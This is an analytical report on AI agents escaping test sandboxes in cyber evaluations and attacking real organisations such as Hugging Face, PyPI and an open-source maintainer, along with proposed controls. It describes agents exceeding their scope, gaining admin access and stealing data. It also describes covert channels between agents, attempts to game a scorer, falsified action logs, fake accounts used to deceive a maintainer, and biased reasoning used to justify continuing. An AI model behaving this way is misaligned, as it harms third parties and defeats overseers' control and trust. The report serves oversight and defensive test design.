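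Omer Nevo, co-founder and chief technology officer of Irregular, told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist in *We still have a lot to improve* that the company was still working with its clients to understand what had happened. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests securely, including standards for internet access.

### OpenAI's test and its isolation

The Hugging Face case began in a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure in July. In ExploitGym, a model receives a software vulnerability and has to build a working attack. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The internal model took most of the actions that followed.

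OpenAI later tested some of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments with its usual product software and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The automatic review system from its released products would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These are OpenAI's own results, but they raise a doubt about the test design. OpenAI could perhaps have kept an instruction to stay within bounds without spoiling the measurement, because such an instruction does not stop a model from attacking its assigned target.

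The design relied on isolation, with each agent in its own container and no intended way to communicate with the others. But all the agents used the same login to an internal package server, which was meant to supply software. They could leave messages on it for other agents to find.

The tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

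### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had seen related behaviour two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. It tried to get internet access by attacking the package server, but failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents began to find such notes and reply, using the server as an improvised message board.

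By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the board they used to communicate. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. Communication between agents and escape through the package server, the two main features of the July attack, had therefore already appeared together. Engadget reports that in May OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

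The next warning came from ExploitGym itself, where agents in one run gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June. The following day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to an agent probing machines inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

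OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand how significant the message board was at the time. With hindsight, it accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. A new alert followed the next day, and this time staff discovered that the agents had administrator control. Staff took the server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They also blocked the flaws they had found and reported them to the server's manufacturer. On 7 July they restarted the cyber tests.

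Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the July attack came from later runs and used a different flaw, which nobody at OpenAI knew about. The decision to restart may have mattered more. By then, OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken over the server that was supposed to help isolate them. It repaired the known weaknesses but still gave the agents a server they could all reach. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the restart.

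OpenAI had more warning than the companies in the Irregular cases, where neither the developers nor the test company had noticed the open connection. It had not foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but it had clear evidence that its isolation could fail and that its agents would try to break it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents suspected that Hugging Face held material related to their tasks. They found login credentials that users of the platform had accidentally exposed, shared them on a new message board and looked for ways to get further in. The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July.

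The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines. They took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied data from private datasets, some of which they placed in public repositories. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. They went from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

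Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. The agents stored stolen material in the account of one company's customer, and broke into another customer's application on the cloud service Modal to relay their traffic. Modal says its own platform remained secure. Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems and, on 19 July, gained extensive control over part of the research infrastructure.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about the attack on its internal systems. Staff following up that alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which helped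 the companies see that they were probably looking at the same attack.

The victim therefore noticed the attack several days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts throughout, but found the connection through an alert about something else.

### How many agents took part

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the message board.

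Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% soon took part, even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. The 700 attackers were 58% of the board's users, but they did not decide independently to attack a company, because they read the same messages, shared tools and took assignments from one another. An agent that found the board at the height of the attack was very likely to join, so its joining is only weak evidence of what it would have done alone.

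The investigators also partly disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate correct flags for any task. They did not simply submit these flags, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face partly to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

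The investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's own response. Because there was so much material, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, an agent had falsified a small part of the record of its own actions. These limits affect the details more than the main finding, since nobody disputes that hundreds of agents took part.

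OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say the report marks every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000, for their experiments. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. Their work is still the best available check on OpenAI's account of the agents, but it does not cover the staff decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

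### The cases compared

The table groups Anthropic's four incidents because the network fault and the instructions were similar in all four. "Not stated" means the company's public statements, as reported in the sources above, do not include the information.

| Case | Network condition | Safeguards removed | What the tester told the model | Harm | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests | Left open by mistake | Cyber classifiers and misuse monitoring; safety training remained | This is a simulation with no internet access | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted, malware run on 15 systems, several organisations' systems entered | Anthropic, from transcripts; PyPI had already removed the malicious package |
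| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Left open by mistake | Some; details not stated | There is no internet access | One website entered and operated with its own credentials | Irregular, which told OpenAI |
| Meta model in Irregular's tests | Left open by mistake | Not stated | Not stated | One company's systems entered and, according to The Information, altered | Irregular, which told Meta |
| Google model in Irregular's tests | Left open by mistake | Not stated | Obtain information from a fictional company | Three companies' systems entered; Google reports no damage | Not stated; Irregular told affected developers in late July |
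| OpenAI models in OpenAI's own test | Closed; the models obtained access | Classifiers, product system prompts and automatic review; refusals reduced | Exploit a given vulnerability and retrieve a flag | 41 Hugging Face servers compromised, credentials, code and private data taken, smaller intrusions elsewhere | Hugging Face |

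## How far did the models' own behaviour cause the intrusions?

There are two main explanations for the intrusions. According to the set-up explanation, the models did roughly what the testers asked. On this account, they were told to attack and mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and the testers' errors led to the harm. According to the misalignment explanation, some models had good evidence that their targets were real, or deceived people without being told to, and continued because doing so helped them finish the task.

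Both explanations can be true of the same incident, since an intrusion may need both an open connection and a model that fails to stop. Anthropic and AISI have therefore tested what changes when the set-up is different or another model is put in the same position.

### Evidence that the set-up failed

Anthropic argued for the set-up explanation in July. Designers make simulated networks realistic, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. Because the prompt had also ruled out internet access, Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for the models to conclude that whatever they reached was simulated.

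Some of the later evidence supports this. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times.

The internal research model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic later replayed this run with an extra instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Having that option might have prevented this intrusion even with the internet connection open.

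The test set-up explains the models' behaviour less well in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI describes its models' actions there as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacking Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, so mistaking real systems for simulated ones cannot explain it.

### What each model took its target to be

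Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew the company's earlier claim about what its models believed. In July, Anthropic had based that claim on the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces before each action. It now says it should not have made such strong claims from that reasoning alone.

For the September assessment, Anthropic also interrupted copies of the runs to ask the model questions. In other experiments, it restarted a run from a chosen point, changed the evidence the model saw, and counted how often the model still took the harmful action. These methods have weaknesses because the models' answers depended on how Anthropic phrased the question, and because other AI models simulated much of the environment and graded the results.

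The models had made different mistakes:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked, it said in 75% of answers that it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none.
- **The internal research model** spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.
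- **The early Opus 4.6** never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it found as part of the exercise and almost never considered that they might belong to someone else.
- **Mythos 5** repeatedly called the internet a simulation, even after finding strong evidence against this.

Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was permitted to do, which a clearer prompt could have addressed. In replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed an established business made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model should have questioned whether it was authorized without any of these cues, but Anthropic had never told it which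 systems were in scope.

The results for the internal research model undermine one of Anthropic's more hopeful findings from July, that its most advanced model was the one that stopped when it recognised a real target. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The original outcome was partly luck, although the model may have had other chances to stop later.

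### Whether Mythos 5's mistake caused its attack

The set-up explanation depends most on the claim that a false belief caused the attack. Anthropic tested this claim for Mythos 5 by changing the evidence and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

Early in the run that led to the malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading it to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% as real.

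The model's answers also changed as it became more committed to the plan. Soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although it had not found good evidence that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the internet might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, roughly as often as before. So at that point, what it said about the target had little influence on what it did.

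The model responded to an explicit correction. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

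Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing its task despite possible harm. The evidence does not establish that the model knew it was attacking real systems and hid that knowledge. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity found some hints of unspoken doubt, but the company considers those results inconclusive.

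### AISI's replays of the attack on the open-source project

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar investigation at AISI, starting from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change to myNetwork. In long runs, software periodically replaces the full record with a summary so that the model can keep working, and the original summary in this run described real people with words such as "persona". They made this wording neutral, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was live. They let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns.

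After about four of these changes, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 changes, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the investigators also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

These results measure whether the model abandons an attack it has already prepared, and the investigators counted further preparation as continuing the attack. They also note that testers would normally put limits in the prompt, where the model might give them more weight. Anthropic's finding about the timing of reminders may explain some of the difference between its results and AISI's, since information in a summary gets older with every turn.

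Mythos 5 often gave plainly invalid arguments for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. When asked about this, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It sometimes argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be the intended way in, which assumes what it was trying to show. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

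The UK incident also involved deception, which makes it harder to explain by the set-up alone. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions in the company's four incidents. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that, after Demir's warning, the agent in the UK test rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove evidence. It then used its first fake account to thank its second for a supposedly independent check. Nobody had told the agent to do this. If it took the maintainer for a scripted character, it may have treated the deception as part of the exercise. AISI's replays weaken that excuse, because Mythos 5 went on attacking even in versions where it would say, if asked, that a real person would be harmed.

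Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would cause harm. The result depended partly on how AISI worded the question. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed clear evidence of a gap between what they said and what they did.

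Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the choice of model mattered, because the prompt and the earlier events were the same. The two teams shared findings, so their investigations were not wholly separate. Each organisation also has a stake in the answer, AISI as the operator and Anthropic as the developer.

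### How often models attack outsiders in simulations

To find out whether the UK attack was an isolated case, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and the investigators recorded whether the model attacked someone other than the permitted target. As in the July test, the developers' cyber classifiers were off. None of the models' actions reached the real internet.

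*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* describes how AISI had used this evaluation in September to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's October study, the figures were 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol.

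Anthropic built its own simulation, in which the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the stated scope. The table compares the results.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not reported |
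| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not reported |

Mythos 5 did worst in both simulations, but other models' rates differed widely between the two. Opus 5 scored 1% in one and 31% in the other. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, including faking an identity, and because the AI system running its simulation actively tried to provoke misconduct. Neither set of figures can therefore be used to estimate how often a model would attack outsiders in a real test.

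A low rate does not always show good judgement either. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main explanation in their reasoning was that it would be impractical. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and the newer Anthropic models more often gave up because the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

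### Better training or better recognition of tests

Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in both simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the newer models recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic's September assessment gives some evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. On a new evaluation of such reasoning, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than the company's earlier models, and Opus 5 improved during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic also found that adding tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on the same evaluation. The company considers this a likely but unproven explanation for the improvement.

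AISI's doubt comes from what the models wrote about the test. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from better training, and they do not claim that it explains the whole improvement.

Anthropic's training results do not settle whether its models' behaviour really improved, because a model could also become better at recognising tests as training continues. Its replays of real transcripts are somewhat stronger evidence, since they began with real events. In these replays, Mythos 5.1 consistently chose less aggressive actions than the models in the original incidents. Opus 5 usually did too, but in the replay of the internal research model's run, it almost never held back before attacking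 the neighbouring machines. The improvement is probably partly real, but the evidence does not show how large it is.

Models that say the environment is fake and attack anyway pose the opposite difficulty. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra said that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it was right. It might have been more careful with real people. In Anthropic's simulation, too, the models committed severe harm only when they described the infrastructure or the people as simulated.

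AISI nevertheless recommends treating such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, because models also claim to be in a simulation when they are not, most clearly in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI has also reported signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. A model that attacks whenever it decides its target is fake is safe only if it can reliably tell fake targets from real ones.

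### Why a model's misconduct does not excuse the people running it

Together, the experiments suggest that both the test set-up and the models' own behaviour contributed to the intrusions. The set-up let the models reach outsiders' systems and often left them with no legitimate way to finish. Some models, Mythos 5 in particular, then continued despite evidence that should have stopped them. But the blame cannot be split between the testers and the model, because a model cannot compensate a victim or answer for its actions, so people still have to account for the part it played.

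The operator is still responsible because tests exist to find out how a model behaves. An operator who removes a model's filters and orders it to attack cannot reasonably rely on the model's judgement to protect outsiders. Anthropic accepts a version of this, writing that safety tests come before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

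The models' own behaviour would matter more if an operator had taken proper precautions and its model had defeated them in a way nobody could have expected. OpenAI's case comes closest, because its models used an unknown flaw to get online, but OpenAI already had reason to doubt that the models were isolated. AISI's test had no barrier to the internet for the model to defeat.

Misconduct by the model can still shift some responsibility towards the developer. The testers control the prompt and the network, but the developer decides what the model learns to do when a task becomes impossible. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the released version of Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. Both had the same prompt and simulated network, so their training probably explains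 the difference.

The developer also has information that an outside evaluator lacks. AISI suspects that training favoured reasoning that helps a model complete its task, but says it cannot test this properly without details of the training process. Anthropic, which has those details, found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the conduct in the incident, so this does not prove that the faulty tasks produced it. But only the developer was in a position to notice the pattern and warn others.

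Shifting blame from the test to the training matters most when different organisations train and test the model, as in AISI's case. When OpenAI ran its own model on its own infrastructure, that shift moved responsibility from one part of the company to another. Anthropic also wrote the prompt for the tests it ran with Irregular, so it was responsible for more than the model.

### When the conduct became foreseeable

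How much blame people deserve for a model's misconduct depends partly on whether they could have expected it. It is enough that they could foresee the general kind of conduct, even if they could not foresee the exact attack. In this case, the conduct is a model getting stuck and looking for a way forward outside its permitted targets. The legal test of foreseeability is a separate matter.

Anthropic had some early signs before the September assessment. It had reported that Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. It had also seen Claude Fable 5 justify price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic regards the 2026 incidents as more severe examples of the same tendencies, not a new kind of misalignment. That makes the incidents harder to call unforeseeable, although the January intrusion happened before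 Mythos Preview came out in April, so that model's behaviour could not have helped anyone foresee it.

Anthropic could also have learned more by testing for this behaviour. It says it had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It later built such a test, and also ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. In the programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, so the tendency was not limited to the newest models or to hacking tasks.

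For the tests that were supposed to be offline, however, Anthropic and Irregular had to foresee both that a model might misbehave and that the connection might be open. The more likely a model is to attack whatever it can reach, the stronger the reason to check the network settings before relying on them.

OpenAI had the most specific warning, because it already knew that agents had taken over the package server when it restarted its tests in July. Another escape was foreseeable by then, even if nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target.

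AISI's test began later still, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. That left little time to redesign the test, but enough to postpone it. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations by then, though it did not say so publicly until the end of the month.

A restricted connection would have blocked the false identities and malicious bug fixes, whether or not AISI predicted them. To see the need for that restriction, AISI only had to expect that an agent might act against someone outside the range. AISI could fairly say that it did not expect the deception, which was worse than any it had seen before.

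Since the disclosures of July and August, no evaluator can reasonably be surprised by this kind of conduct. The later studies also identified the models that attacked outsiders most often. An operator who now gives Mythos 5 an impossible hacking task and an open connection would be taking a risk that both its developer and AISI have documented.

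## What controls should be in place before such a test runs?

An operator that can't rely on a hacking model's judgement has to protect outsiders through how it builds and supervises the test. Common practice among evaluators has not been good enough. AISI said after its July incident that its settings, an open connection and disabled filters, had been common practice.

Evaluators and governments have since begun to publish guidance on better controls, all of it voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the practices AISI thinks developers of the most capable models most urgently need. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements, though the work could later inform formal standards. Four days later, three US agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially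 agents with reduced safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* identifies the agencies as the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security and intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers cyber tests with safeguards reduced or switched off.

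The table lists the controls that emerge from this guidance and from the evaluators' accounts of their own mistakes.

| Control | Failure in 2026 that it answers |
|---|---|
| No internet access unless someone has justified it | AISI gave agents an open connection as standard practice |
| A list of permitted destinations, agreed in advance | AISI's agents could contact any site or person they found |
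| A check of the real connection against the prompt | Models in Irregular's environments had instructions saying they were offline, but they were online |
| A full written scope | AISI's prompt had no rule on internet use or on deceiving people |
| Proof that the intended route works | AISI's prompt put the first target off limits in some runs, and some of Anthropic's models could not reach their targets |
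| Fictional names checked against real domains | Irregular's fictional company shared a name with a real one |
| Live monitoring, with power to stop a run | AISI's agents were active for three days before an alert, and OpenAI staff let a test continue after a warning |
| Review of transcripts afterwards | Anthropic did not find its January intrusion until August |

### What penetration testers already do

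Companies have long hired people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. NIST's Special Publication 800-115, a 2008 guide to security testing, describes the rules of engagement that the two sides agree on beforehand. These rules give the testers written authority for specified activities, list the systems they may and may not attack, and set the criteria for halting the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary by a security practitioner, adds that testers usually have to tell the client if they come across data from its live systems.

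The prompt served partly as rules of engagement in the 2026 tests, but it is a poor substitute for them. A model can't phone the client when something looks wrong, as a human tester can. It has only its training and the text in its context, and Opus 4.7 carried on after reaching a real company's live data. Software or a person watching the run therefore has to enforce any stop condition, without relying on the model to stop itself.

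Penetration testers also need the owner's consent, because they attack real systems. A capability test attacks a target that the tester built, so nobody else has to agree to it as long as the model stays inside the sandbox. If the sandbox has a route to the internet, the model can reach machines whose owners haven't consented, and the operator has to either get their permission or keep the model away from those machines.

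The SC Media commentary also points out that scoping rules assume the test environment behaves as both parties expect. In Irregular's tests, both firms were wrong about the network, and a well-drafted list of targets would not have revealed their mistake. Tests therefore need a technical check as well as rules of engagement.

### Restricting the connection

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, supported the work. AISI described these changes as a first phase, with more to do.

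For tests that still need outside resources, the US agencies recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks traffic to all but permitted destinations, and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic.

An allowlist has to restrict what the agent can do at each address as well as which addresses it can reach. The Mythos 5 agent submitted its malicious code on GitHub, which is also an obvious place to download tools, so a list that permitted all access to GitHub would have left that attack open. A gateway that allowed downloads but blocked new accounts, logins and uploads could have stopped it. The same applies to PyPI, where a model might have good reason to fetch packages but not to publish them.

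Even limited internet access is hard to secure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut most of the routes by which models in training and testing might get online, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then told AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

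Other agents escaped the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some also passed messages between isolated machines by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and told the affected suppliers. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that the company contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and several other open-source projects. Many other operators build their sandboxes from the same software, so they would have had the same weaknesses.

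OpenAI had already had a more ordinary failure on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS server, which looks up internet addresses. The company stopped its main training work for almost two weeks and resumed on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new setup, in which the model has few privileges inside its sandbox, a virtual machine separates the sandbox from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company now says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

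The US agencies tell operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They recommend discarding infrastructure after a single run where possible. Doing so would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave messages for one another on a shared package server. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, which limits what an agent can do with a login it was not supposed to keep.

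An AI agent told to test the barriers by trying to reach the internet may succeed, and it is then an uncontained hacking agent. The US agencies therefore advise using AI for this testing only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. This limit is fairly weak because it does not protect systems that aren't critical, such as a student's GitHub project or a small company's website. An operator who wants to protect outsiders should stop the agent as soon as it proves that a route to the internet exists.

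### Checking the connection against the prompt

Anthropic wrote in July that carefully validating every internet access path before its tests began would have helped expose the open connection. The most direct check is to try to reach an outside address from the machine the agent will use. Asking the other firm how the network is configured is less reliable, because Anthropic and Irregular were each honestly mistaken about it. The operator also has to repeat the check whenever someone changes the environment.

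The US agencies recommend a check of this kind before operators restart agents after an incident. It covers the monitors, logs, lists of permitted destinations and means of shutting a run down. Operators have no good reason to wait for an incident before doing it.

After finding an open connection, somebody has to compare it with the prompt. If the prompt rules out internet access but the machine has it, the operator can close the connection or correct the prompt. Closing the connection is better, and the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

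This check would not have helped AISI, because the connection was deliberate. On 7 July, less than three weeks before its agents began attacking people, AISI published an account of using advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search can't find a risk that the operator has chosen to accept, so someone has to review those choices too. The US agencies ask for a structured risk assessment before each training run or test, and for senior leaders to be satisfied about the risk before work starts.

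### Setting a task the model can finish

The US agencies ask operators to define each agent's boundaries and permitted actions. A fuller scope than the one in AISI's prompt would cover outside accounts and services, contact with people, and what the agent should do if it gets stuck.

It is uncertain how much the wording helps. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. Tests that last dozens of hours take far more than three turns, so an operator may need to repeat the limits during the run. The operator also needs a network that enforces them.

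AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route leads to a solution. A convincing check would be for a person or a prepared script to complete the task in the same environment and under the same instructions as the model. This would have caught AISI's error, because the first permitted step was missing. The operator also has to keep checking during the run that the target is reachable. The internal research model's target machine shut down only after 24 hours, so a check before the run would have missed that fault.

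Test designers can't always prove that a useful test has a solution. Evaluators learn most about the strongest models from problems that nobody has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The operator can still give the model a working way to stop, which was effective in Anthropic's replays of the internal research model's run. This control takes little effort and matters most when the designer can't promise that a solution exists. It doesn't replace a closed network, because a model that thinks a solution exists may keep looking for one.

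Fictional names are easier to deal with. Irregular plans to check them again before each run, but a designer can make this check unnecessary by using web addresses that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model may recognise such an address as artificial and behave differently.

### Watching the run and stopping it

AISI has promised monitoring built for each evaluation that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, because its general security monitoring was slow to catch the agents in July. In August, OpenAI set a target of alerting its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models, according to *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

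Responding within half an hour would have been a great improvement in the Hugging Face case, where the main attack lasted for days. It would have helped less with the malicious PyPI package, which was online for only about an hour. The monitor has to block actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing software or sending a message to a stranger, before they happen.

The choice of what to monitor also matters. OpenAI evaluates how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. But reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with the Mythos 5 attack. An alarm on outgoing traffic doesn't have this weakness. The US agencies also suggest canaries, decoys placed where no agent should be able to go, so any contact with one shows that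 an agent has left its bounds.

According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. OpenAI can check its claim about monitoring only against attempts it has discovered in some other way.

A test needs a stop rule written beforehand, because staff may not act on an alert. In June, an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to ExploitGym, but they advised against stopping it. With such a rule, the decision would not have been left to them. The US agencies recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or are tampered with. The Australian guidance adds that operators should rehearse an emergency shutdown, since an untried procedure may not work when it is needed. Restarting a test should be harder than stopping it. Under the US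 practices, OpenAI's senior leaders would have had to be satisfied with the risk before the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

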